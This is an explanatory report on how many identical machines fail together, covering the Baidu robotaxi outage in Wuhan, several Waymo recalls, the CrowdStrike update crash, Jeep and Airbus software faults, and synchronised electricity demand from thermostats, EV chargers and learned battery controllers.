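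In their statement, the police gave a "system failure" as the preliminary cause, said that passengers had left the cars safely and uninjured, and promised further investigation. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) traces the well-known figure of at least 100 cars not to this statement but to a traffic officer in a video from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. A retrospective published in July on the news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), put the number at 80 to 100. Either figure is around a tenth of Baidu's Wuhan fleet, but nobody has published how many of the cars were on the road that evening, so the share of cars in service that stopped could have been much larger.

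Passengers' experiences differed widely. Wang Zhen (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, interviewed a man whose car halted on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Another passenger, described in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), waited ten minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached a person within seconds and walked away. 凤凰网 reported that a third passenger said the emergency button had cut off every call and that reaching the helpline took more than 20 attempts. This looks like another overloaded team, although a network fault could also have dropped the calls.

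Reports of collisions differ. The police reported no injuries. Wang Zhen described online videos in which other vehicles had run into the back of stopped robotaxis, and The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) mentions a clip that appeared to show a collision on a highway. The July retrospective stated that the stoppage had caused several rear-end crashes. These accounts could all be true, since minor crashes often injure no one. Several collisions probably happened, but no official count seems to exist.

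### Wuhan: what other people inferred

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang Zhen that because so many cars had stopped at once, the cause was more likely a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central systems than a failure of the driving software. An unnamed industry source suggested to The Paper that an unexpected event had triggered the cars' own safety checks, which then stopped them as a precaution. The two explanations are compatible, because losing the connection might trigger a car's safety checks and make it stop where it is.

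By July, the press was reporting an expert's opinion as fact. The retrospective on 凤凰网 stated, without citing an investigation, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and that this had triggered a "minimal-risk strategy", the industry's name for what a car does when it cannot carry on normally. Wuhan's transport bureau had promised on 2 April to publish its findings, but in early September FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still disclosed neither the cause nor its repairs. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) still referred only to an abnormal stoppage of multiple cars.

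A network fault is the best available explanation, since it accounts for both the timing and the messages passengers received. But a faulty update or a wrong server command could look the same from the street, and a customer-service agent may say "network fault" without knowing much about the cause. Several Apollo Go cars had also stalled in Wuhan earlier, in July 2024, and a mapping fault interrupted the service the following month.

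### China's permit freeze

Baidu's outage soon led to restrictions on other companies. In April, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Companies could not add robotaxis, begin new test projects or enter new cities. The industry ministry and two other agencies called in officials from cities with driverless vehicles and told them to carry out a full safety review and improve their monitoring. Baidu's service in Wuhan closed, while competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

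The permit freeze lasted about three months. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reported on 23 July that permits were available again. Permitting had resumed only in some cities, and one of the first permits went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*. That report also relies on unnamed sources.

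Wuhan has recovered more slowly. In early August, people could again book an Apollo Go car in three districts away from the busiest parts of the city. FintecDaily found that some users completed trips in one of these districts, while users in another waited a long time without finding a car. In November, local officials said Baidu was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return of its commercial pilot. Eight months after the outage, there was still no sign of a full service, whereas Waymo had reopened in San Francisco within a day.

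New rules followed, although they may already have been planned. A draft mandatory national standard completed in June requires a car to cope by itself when communications become unstable or remote assistance fails. In August, China announced its first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles (Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). Later that month, legislators began considering a road-safety law that would require the manufacturer or importer to deal with traffic violations that occur while a car is driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Apollo Go also changed its terms so that passengers accept network failures, communication breakdowns and power faults as known risks when they order a ride.

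### A weakness in every car, but 13 failures

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly its whole US fleet because of how its software handled road works. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 cases in which a car drove into a freeway construction zone, six of them in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. The company blamed a software issue and restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix, but the cars continued to use ordinary streets. ABC7 did not report any injuries or collisions.

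This case is much closer to one flawed model in thousands of machines than either mass stoppage was. But only one failure occurred for every 300 cars over two months, or about one every five days across the fleet. A car had to reach a closed section of freeway that its software misunderstood, and few cars did that at the same time. In the earlier formula for copies of one model, ρ may have been high, but c, the overlap between the cars' situations, was low. In the San Francisco blackout, c rose across a third of the city in an afternoon.

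Each month's cases came from one city, so the 13 cases were not spread completely at random. Several cars may have had trouble at the same road works, but ABC7 did not give the exact dates or places needed to check.

Scattered failures give the operator more time to respond. Waymo could restrict its fleet after 13 incidents, before most of its cars had encountered the hazard. During the blackout, less than an hour passed between the surge in requests and Waymo's decision to suspend the service. But with scattered failures, somebody has to recognise that a few incidents in two cities come from the same fault. Each incident may also be more dangerous than a stalled taxi, because a car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed could kill a road worker.

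Waymo's response also affected the whole fleet at once, since every car with the faulty software needed the restriction, but this was a controlled loss of service rather than a breakdown. The restriction did not end the problem. On 17 November, California regulators barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after a series of safety incidents, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). Three days later, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026) reported that the company had paused freeway driving nationwide because its cars were struggling with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

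### When stopping is itself a hazard

When a single driverless car on a quiet street can't determine how to proceed, stopping is usually safer than continuing, provided that other traffic can get around it and help will arrive soon. Both become less likely as more cars stop. In San Francisco, the stationary cars added to the congestion that emergency vehicles had to get through, and in Wuhan they stranded passengers in live traffic on elevated roads. Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over. The passenger on the Third Ring Road said that his car did leave the main carriageway, but only after its in-car emergency service responded.

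After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of battery while waiting and needed a tow truck, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record, a registry of incidents involving robots and autonomous vehicles. One car caught fire after driving over fireworks, but nobody reported an injury. The traffic jam is enough to explain why the cars got stuck together, without a shared fault in their driving model.

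Waymo's next large test in the city was a storm that approached the Bay Area on 18 November 2026. The company followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars on the road before the worst of the rain. Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets, and Waymo paused the service at around 11 a.m. (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). With fewer cars out, its staff had fewer to rescue. Waymo could not have taken the same precaution before the substation fire because the fire, unlike most storms, came without a forecast.

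## How does one faulty software update disable millions of machines?

A faulty update can disable millions of machines because the maker sends them all the same file, sometimes before anyone can notice the first failures. On 19 July 2024, an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. That update did not contain an AI model, but makers of cars and robots send out new model weights in much the same way as other software, and faults can get past their checks for similar reasons.

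### From the engineer to the device

To make an over-the-air update, engineers write code or train a model, then package the result as a file. They test the file in simulation and on sample devices. Servers then send it to the devices, which install and activate it, often by restarting.

A mistake in an update can go unnoticed at every stage. Two teams may build parts that each look correct but don't work together. Tests cover only the situations that testers thought to include. The device usually checks the update's digital signature, but this confirms only that the file came from the maker and did not change on the way, so a file that was already faulty when the maker sent it will pass. Many devices also keep a copy of the old version and return to it if the new one fails to start, but this is little help if the new version starts normally and fails an hour later, for example while a car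 is on a motorway.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors a computer for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. New versions of the sensor, including its AI models, went through extensive testing and a staged rollout that began with CrowdStrike's own staff. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between these releases, CrowdStrike sent out "Rapid Response Content", configuration data listing patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. This content had to keep up with new attacks, so it went out without a staged rollout, and customers had no comparable control over it.

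The outage began with a coding mistake. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a version of the sensor that could look for attacks involving named pipes, which programs on a computer use to exchange data. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The mismatch went unnoticed for almost five months because nothing used the last field, the 21st. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard there, which matches any value, so the sensor never had to look one up. A stress test in March did not reveal the problem. The company then sent customers four sets of patterns in March and April, which also left the field unused and worked normally.

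On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. A program called the Content Validator checked the file before release and approved it, because the program was written to expect 21 values from the sensor, as the definition specified. CrowdStrike relied on this check and on the earlier successes, and did not first run the new patterns in the sensor.

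The next time Windows notified the sensor of activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20. It treated whatever it found past the end of the list as a memory address and tried to use it. The address was invalid, and because the error occurred in the kernel, Windows crashed. A simple check that the list had a 21st entry would have prevented this, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

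Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft attributes the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity with companies that run critical services. Spread over the 78 minutes, the 8.5 million machines average more than 100,000 a minute. Computers that were switched off or offline during that time were not affected, nor were Macs and Linux machines.

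Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. The sensor saves such files to disk, and its kernel driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts before other programs. A crashed computer would therefore restart, load the same file and often crash again before it could download the corrected version. Microsoft published instructions and scripts for manual repair and assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its usual level, within the normal weekly variation.

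Manual repair would be much harder for a fleet of home devices. One technician visiting 20 homes a day would need 50,000 working days to repair a million thermostats or batteries. Owners could do some of the work themselves only if the maker had given them a way to restore the old software.

CrowdStrike had released the faulty code through its careful, staged process, but the fault could not appear on customers' computers until a file used the 21st field. The file that did so went through the faster process because it was considered only configuration data. A maker could be tempted to treat model weights the same way, since they are also data rather than code. CrowdStrike shipped its own AI models with new versions of the program, not through the faster process.

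### A car that lost power on the road

In October 2025, an over-the-air update caused some Jeeps to lose power while moving. WardsAuto describes it as an infotainment update that some owners installed on 10 October. The manufacturer, FCA US, gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The recall covers 24,238 Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids.

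According to the filing, the faulty software was in the module that connects the car to outside networks. Incomplete communication between this module and the processor that controls the hybrid drive could make the processor reset. If that happened on the road, the car could lose power without warning. Someone testing only the infotainment and network features might have missed the problem.

FCA US opened an investigation on 14 October. NHTSA called the company the same day to say it had received more than 200 complaints. FCA US did not report how many cars had lost power, but it knew of no accidents or injuries as of 15 October.

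By the time it filed the recall on 17 October, the company had stopped the power losses with an "update to the backend policy". This was presumably a change on its own servers, which would not have required a visit to a dealer. The permanent repair took longer, and FCA US's interim letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, still described it as forthcoming.

### A safety improvement that made aircraft vulnerable

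On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet. The movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened while one flight-control computer was taking over from another (*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators, BEA). The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), a site that republishes US accident records.

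Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, linked the weakness to software version L104 in the computers that move the elevators and ailerons. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. European and US regulators ordered airlines to correct each affected aircraft before it carried passengers again.

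Airbus had introduced L104 to make flying safer. Its catalogue for airlines, *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024), presents L104 as a way to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Among other changes, L104 kept some automatic protections working after other systems failed.

New software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation even if the hardware stays the same. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in the computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) explains that aircraft systems usually cope by having several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that is wrong. Programmers can also store three copies of important data. Daniels, who has developed aircraft software, guesses that L104's new functions lacked enough of these protections. US investigators had not finished their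 work when he wrote in May 2026, and Airbus had called the software only a possible contributing factor.

The usual repair was to reinstall the previous software version, which lacked L104's new protections. Technicians had to work on each aircraft rather than send the software over the air. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), an order from the US aviation regulator, estimates three hours of labour per aircraft. The National (2025) cited industry sources who expected about two-thirds of the affected jets to need only the older software and hundreds to need new hardware. The work went quickly, and on 1 December Airbus (2025) reported that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft were still awaiting repair.

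### An update that made robotaxis pass school buses

A 2025 Waymo update is the clearest public example of a release that made a deployed robotaxi fleet worse at something. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. After the update, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out.

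The company explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was already designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this had not previously caused the problem. A release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car out of the way.

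Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident occurred on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. They fixed all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. Claims Journal (2025) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, though some may have had other causes. There were no collisions, and Waymo said the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians. But in a complaint quoted by Government Technology, a school district described a car passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district also said Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended".

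### Faults that appear at once and faults that wait

| Update | Machines affected | Known harm | Time to find the fault | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | About 8.5 million computers | Wide disruption to businesses and services | 78 minutes to withdraw the file | 10 days for about 99% |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025 | 24,238 cars | Power losses; no known accidents or injuries | 4 days to open an investigation | Temporary fix within a week |
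| Airbus L104, recalled November 2025 | About 6,000 aircraft | 22 minor injuries on one flight | 29 days from the incident to the alert | 3 days for all but about 100 |
| Waymo, August 2025 release | 3,067 cars | 12 citations; no collisions | 1 to 5 weeks after the first known case | 8 weeks after the first known case |

The CrowdStrike fault caused by far the most simultaneous failures, but it was obvious almost immediately because the sensor receives notifications about named pipes during normal operation. A fault with a rarer trigger may reach every device before the trigger occurs, and engineers may not connect the resulting failures with an update they released months earlier.

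Suppose N devices have the same fault and each has a probability q of meeting the trigger on a given day. The fleet will have about Nq failures a day, so the first will take roughly 1/(Nq) days to appear. If q is one in a million, a fleet of 1,000 devices would run for almost three years before its first failure, while a fleet of a million would probably have one within a day or two. Rare faults therefore appear sooner in large fleets, although the maker then has more devices to repair.

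The estimate assumes that devices meet the trigger at unrelated times, which was not true of Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), 12 of the 13 known cases occurred on two days, with five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May.

Strong solar storms raise radiation levels along many flight routes at once, so although the one known incident involved a single A320, the next could have involved many. This helps explain why regulators did not let airlines wait for the next scheduled maintenance.

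An operator that knows what triggers this kind of fault can sometimes contain it before repairing it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and slowed down, but still drove into it. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its whole fleet away from fast roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists 3,791 vehicles with the fault, and Waymo was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. CrowdStrike's customers could not contain their fault in this way, because they could not realistically stop Windows from using named pipes.

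### When the update is a set of weights

Waymo has not disclosed whether the August release changed its prediction model's weights, its ordinary code or both. Trained networks do much of the prediction in its cars, so new weights are a plausible explanation, but no operator appears to have published a confirmed case of new weights alone making a fleet of physical devices worse. The school-bus fault still illustrates the main difficulty with updating a model, because a change presumably meant to improve predictions broke behaviour that had been working.

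Engineers can often trace a failure in ordinary code to a particular mistake. Once CrowdStrike's investigators had found the mismatch, they could correct the number, add a check and explain why the same crash would not happen again. A neural network, by contrast, may have millions or billions of weights, and retraining can change nearly all of them. An engineer could compare the old and new files to see which weights had changed, but couldn't tell from that how the car would now behave beside a school bus.

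Automatic checks on the file are also less informative. A model that expects 21 inputs will usually produce an obvious error if it gets 20. But a model trained on distances in metres will accept distances in feet from the device and give bad answers. The same can happen if a camera's colours or position differ from those in the training data. In each case the file is intact and the program runs normally.

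Engineers therefore have to judge a new model mainly by running it, and an average score can hide serious new failures. Suppose the old model mishandles 1% of situations and the new one mishandles 0.8%. The new model may have corrected half of the old errors while failing in another 0.3% of situations that the old one handled well. The overall error rate would fall even if the new failures were much more dangerous. To find them, engineers need to compare the two models situation by situation.

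Finding a rare error takes many tests. If a new model wrongly passes a stopped school bus once in every 10,000 encounters, a test with 1,000 encounters has about a 90% chance of showing no error. Engineers would need about 30,000 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each met one stopped bus a day would make the mistake about once every three days. A simulator could run 30,000 encounters before release, but it would reveal the error only if somebody had thought to test school buses and had made the simulated ones realistic enough.

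Code has some of the same problems. Airbus's engineers could read every line of L104, and the weakness still reached thousands of aircraft. Large programs also behave in ways that nobody tested. Code and models differ most in how engineers repair them after a failure. Programmers can often correct one faulty instruction and leave the rest alone, but retraining a model to fix one error may cause another, so engineers have to repeat the tests. They can avoid some of this by writing a rule that overrides the model in a known situation, or by restoring the old weights and losing any improvements in the new ones.

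Bad weights are less likely than bad kernel code to stop a device from starting. A car with a worse prediction model can usually still download a replacement from the maker's servers, so it is less likely to need the kind of manual repair that followed the CrowdStrike update. But a fault that leaves the device running may not trigger an alarm. Monitoring software that checks for crashes and lost connections would not have flagged a Waymo car that drove smoothly past a stopped school bus.

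## How can devices that react to the same signal upset a power grid?

Devices can upset a power grid by changing their electricity use at the same moment, even with no fault or attacker involved. A shared price, timetable or grid frequency can make them all switch at once. Most of the evidence concerns thermostats, timers and solar inverters that follow fixed rules, not AI models. But learned controllers that receive the same price and try to cut electricity bills may well shift their electricity use to the same hour, and researchers have begun to test this in simulations.

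People sometimes change their electricity use at the same time too. Lakshminarayana and colleagues report that when England beat Germany in the Euro 2020 football tournament, British demand rose by about 1 GW at half-time and 1.6 GW after the final whistle. In April 2020, India's government asked citizens to switch off their lights to show support during the pandemic, and national demand fell by 31 GW. Grid operators had forecast both changes and had hydroelectric plants ready to balance them. They would have much less time to respond if a million devices changed their demand together without warning.

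### Why separate thermostats add up to a steady load

An ordinary air conditioner is either on or off. It cools the house to a lower temperature limit, switches off, and starts again when the house warms to an upper limit. Electric water heaters and many heat pumps do the reverse, heating to the upper limit and starting again at the lower one. Callaway (2010), in *Aggregated Electricity Load Modeling & Control for Regulation and Load Following*, estimated that heating and cooling of all kinds used half of the electricity in American homes and businesses.

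A city's electricity demand is much steadier than a single house's because appliances in different houses switch on and off at different times. If 10,000 air conditioners each run 40% of the time, independently of one another, about 4,000 will be running at any moment, with a standard deviation of only 49.

Grid operators would like to use this flexibility. A house can wait ten minutes for cooling without anyone noticing, so its thermostat is a bit like a small battery. Earlier schemes mostly cut power to appliances during peak demand. Callaway's *Tapping the Energy Storage Potential in Electric Loads* (2009) instead developed ways to adjust the temperature settings of a population of appliances, so that their total demand could follow the changing output of wind farms within the hour. But giving all the appliances the same adjustment can destroy the variety that kept demand steady.

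### What happens after a ten-minute pause

*Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (Sinitsyn, Kundu and Backhaus, 2012) describes a simulation of 10,000 air conditioners that drew a steady 60 MW in total. Each ran for about 40% of a cycle lasting about 45 minutes. The researchers then switched them all off for ten minutes.

Demand fell to zero at once, as intended. Every house then grew warmer, including those that had been partway through cooling, and some passed their upper limit. When the ten minutes ended, all the air conditioners in houses above the limit started together, and more joined them over the next few minutes. Few switched off during this time, because a unit normally needs about 18 minutes to cool a house from the upper limit to the lower one. Demand therefore rose past its original 60 MW to more than 100 MW.

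This surge, called the rebound, also leaves many units synchronized, so they finish cooling and switch off at about the same time, then later start together again. In the simulation, after the operator asked for a single ten-minute reduction, demand kept swinging for hours, over several cycles, until differences between the houses had spread out the units' timing.

Changing the temperature settings has a similar effect. When Sinitsyn and colleagues raised every set point by 0.4°C, demand dropped immediately and then oscillated. A one-degree change is harmless in a single house, but in *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers* (2013), the same change to 10,000 simulated units caused large oscillations for several hours.

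The rebound has also been measured in occupied homes. *Large-Scale Demonstration of Precise Demand Response Provided by Residential Heating Systems* (2018) describes tests in which a controller held back a group of household heat pumps. Their demand peaked at 64.8 kW when the controller released them all at noon, but stayed below 32.6 kW when it released them one after another. These amounts are tiny for a grid, but the tests show that simple staggering can halve the rebound peak.

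A controller may be able to avoid the rebound. *Demand Response by Aggregates of Domestic Water Heaters* (2023) simulated a reduction in demand after which the temperature settings went straight back to normal. The rebound was about as large as the original reduction and lasted around an hour. It disappeared when the controller planned the return as part of the service.

Sinitsyn and colleagues propose building the remedy into each thermostat. A unit that is running when the command arrives switches off and records the house's temperature. It then follows its usual temperature limits for one full cycle. When the house next warms to the recorded temperature, the unit switches on, which puts it back where it would have been without the command. Demand still swings once in the other direction, but it settles after about one cycle. The operator can broadcast the command without collecting data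 from each home, which also protects privacy.

### Everyone finds the same cheap hour

A tariff can synchronise devices without any direct command. Many electricity suppliers charge less at night to move demand away from the evening peak. Peninsula Clean Energy, a Californian supplier, found in its *EV Managed Charging Pilot Final Report* that household electricity use among drivers on one electric-car tariff spiked at midnight, when the cheap period began.

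*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with this kind of tariff. The tariff moved car charging to off-peak hours, but it also created "shadow peaks" of simultaneous charging that were larger than the old peaks. These exceeded the capacity of local equipment more often and would force utilities to upgrade it sooner. When a central system managed the charging instead, the cars needed less transformer capacity, and drivers tolerated this well. However, central control also gives many chargers a common point of failure.

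Water heaters can also switch on together when electricity costs more during the day. In a simulation in *Mean Field Control of Thermostatically Controlled Loads as Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2025), electricity was expensive from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. The controller heated the tanks as much as it could before 8 a.m. and restarted a few at around 4 p.m. when they got too cold. By 8 p.m. most of the tanks needed heat, so they came on together. Dividing the customers into three groups with different cheap hours smoothed out the evening peak.

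New peaks in demand are likely to cause problems on local networks before they affect the national grid. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) compares earlier simulations of electric cars that charge when prices are low. In one, about eight cars were enough to overload a neighbourhood transformer. FTI Consulting modelled 200 households on one local line and found a new peak once more than 15% had an electric car. Network charges that reflected the use of local capacity reduced the peak by 8% to 24% when 60% of households had an electric car.

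Most of these simulations assume that the cars don't affect the price. In a real market, an hour that attracts a million cars will not stay the cheapest, and some cars will move to other hours. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) argues that simulations exaggerate the local peaks from home batteries because they leave this out. The objection is good, but it applies better to a whole country than to a single street, because the wholesale price depends on total supply and demand and may hardly change when every car on one transformer starts charging. A Swiss study that included the price feedback still found overloaded substations when only 16% of cars were electric, provided that renewables supplied a medium or high share of the power.

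*An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks in the local grid* (2026) cites work by Ovaere and Vergouwen, who found that real-time prices raise the peak loads of individual households but have little effect on the grid as a whole.

### What learned controllers do

*PowerMarketJax* (2026) tests AI controllers more directly. It is a set of simulated electricity markets for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In one market, 1,200 households, each with solar panels and a battery, trade electricity with each other every 15 minutes.

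Household controllers with separate neural networks still converged on the same daily pattern under both training methods, charging batteries from the midday solar surplus and discharging them during the evening peak. Controllers that shared a network sold the energy the batteries had started with and then kept them almost empty, rather than all charging in the same cheap hour. The best shared version earned the highest average profit, cutting a household's daily cost from €1.20 to between €0.69 and €0.77.

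To understand the difference, the researchers had a growing number of households follow a fixed schedule, charging from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. and discharging from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. A household following it alone gained about €1.13 a day. As others adopted it, their charging raised the midday price and their discharging lowered the evening price. Once 210 to 240 households had joined, fewer than a fifth of the total, each was losing money.

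A controller can learn to avoid hours that many other controllers choose if its training includes them. One trained only on prices from before there were many controllers like it would not have learned this. Copies of it would receive the same forecast and could all choose the same hour. The *PowerMarketJax* result suggests that separately trained models can also converge, because they face the same prices and control similar batteries.

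The size of a new peak also depends on how controllers predict what others will do. *Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (2026) studied customers who pay extra for the electricity they use when demand on the grid is highest. If each customer reacted only to what the others had done last time, the new peak could be higher than the old one, particularly when customers had little flexibility. If they reacted to the average of the others' past behavior, the peak fell reliably. Giving everyone the same forecast could cause herding, and giving customers different forecasts reduced it.

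### When the price reacts to the devices

Price feedback can spread demand out, but with a delay it can also make demand unstable. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, examined what would happen if homes and businesses paid the wholesale price as it changed every few minutes. In their basic model, the grid operator doesn't know how customers will respond to the next price, so it assumes that demand will stay the same as in the last interval. It then sets the price at which generators would supply that amount. If D is the demand at a given price, S is the supply and λₜ is the price in interval t, the rule is

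S(λₜ₊₁) = D(λₜ).

Suppose customers cut their demand by 2% for each 1% rise in price, and generators change their output by 1% for each 1% change in price. If the price starts 1% too high, demand falls to 2% below normal. The operator sees the lower demand and reduces the price, which ends up about 2% too low. Demand then rises to about 4% above normal, the next price is about 4% too high, and the swings keep doubling.

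The outcome depends on θ, the ratio of how strongly customers respond to price to how strongly generators do. In this example θ is 2, so each error is twice as large as the last. If θ were 0.5, each error would be half as large as the last, and the price would settle. Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the largest value of θ at any price is below 1. They also prove an upper limit on volatility that is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), which is 2 at θ = 0.5 and 10 at θ = 0.9. A stable market can therefore become much more volatile as θ approaches 1.

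Automation raises θ. A person who checks a bill once a month barely responds to a price that changes every five minutes, but a battery or car charger can respond to every change. The number of responsive customers also matters, because demand that doesn't change with the price steadies the market. The researchers simulated a grid with an average demand of 4 GW and new prices every five minutes. When nearly all demand responded to price, the market was 51 times as volatile as it was without real-time pricing. In another simulation, with a large fixed demand, it was 2.3 times as volatile. These two simulations also assumed different generation costs, but in further simulations that kept costs the same, volatility still grew as the fixed part of demand shrank.

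The model probably exaggerates the danger for household devices today, because it assumes that customers adjust fully within one interval and that the operator has only a crude forecast. According to the paper, limiting how fast demand can change would be stabilising. A tariff with hourly prices published a day ahead also breaks the five-minute loop, although it can still produce a midnight spike.

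Thermostats can combine price instability with the cycling problem. *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control* (2017) simulated 1,000 air conditioners in a local market. When demand reached the power line's limit, the market raised the price to keep demand from exceeding it. A sharp fall in the underlying price made demand oscillate widely and hit the limit repeatedly. Giving the houses different temperature settings did not prevent this, so natural variety can't always be relied on to break up a synchronised group, at least when price and demand affect each other.

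### Adding a random delay

One remedy is for each device to wait a random time before it acts. Suppose that a million car chargers, each drawing 7 kW, are due to start at midnight. Together they would add 7 GW almost at once, over four times the surge after the England match. If each waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about 1,667 will start each second, since 1,000,000/600 ≈ 1,667. The demand added each second is

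1,667 × 7 kW ≈ 11.7 MW.

After one minute the chargers draw about 700 MW, and they reach 7 GW only after ten. An operator that can't supply an extra 7 GW in a second has a reasonable chance of keeping up with a steady rise of 12 MW a second, especially if it happens every night. The delays don't need a central computer or communication between chargers, so they still work when the network is down.

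Britain made this a legal requirement in *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021). By default, a charge point must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, before it starts charging or changes its rate. The rule covers sudden falls in demand as well as sudden rises. Charge points must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. With random delays of up to 30 minutes, the million chargers would add about 3.9 MW of demand a second.

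The regulations allow some exceptions. The owner can cancel the delay, for example to charge before an urgent trip. A charge point doesn't add a second delay if an equivalent one has already taken effect. It also skips the delay while providing "response" services to the grid, because these can require faster action than a ten-minute delay would allow. The companies running these services therefore have to prevent harmful synchronisation in some other way.

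The regulations also require default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change these hours, but many people never change a default, so the rule could create a rush of charging at 10 p.m. The random delay makes that rush less sudden.

Randomly delaying each car's start by up to ten minutes does little to reduce peak demand. If a million cars each need 14 kWh and charge at 7 kW, each takes two hours, so after ten minutes all of them are still charging and drawing a total of 7 GW. To lower the peak, the starting times must be spread over a period longer than the charging time. With random starts over six hours, about a third of the cars would be charging at once, drawing about 2.3 GW. A ten-minute delay can therefore help protect the national grid's frequency, but it can't prevent a transformer from overloading on a street where everyone charges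 at midnight.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Random delays also can't help with devices that have to react to the grid within a fraction of a second. Germany discovered in time that it had many such devices, the inverters that connect rooftop solar panels to the grid. An inverter constantly measures the grid frequency and disconnects if the frequency moves too far from 50 Hz. German rules had led many inverters to share the same upper limit, 50.2 Hz.

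Having solar panels disconnect at 50.2 Hz made sense when solar power was rare, because switching off a few panels would help to remove a surplus of power. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* explains that generous incentives then made the number of installations grow very fast. With hundreds of thousands of them, a small surplus on a sunny day could push the frequency to 50.2 Hz and make them all disconnect. The surplus would become a huge shortage and the frequency would plunge, even though every inverter had worked as programmed.

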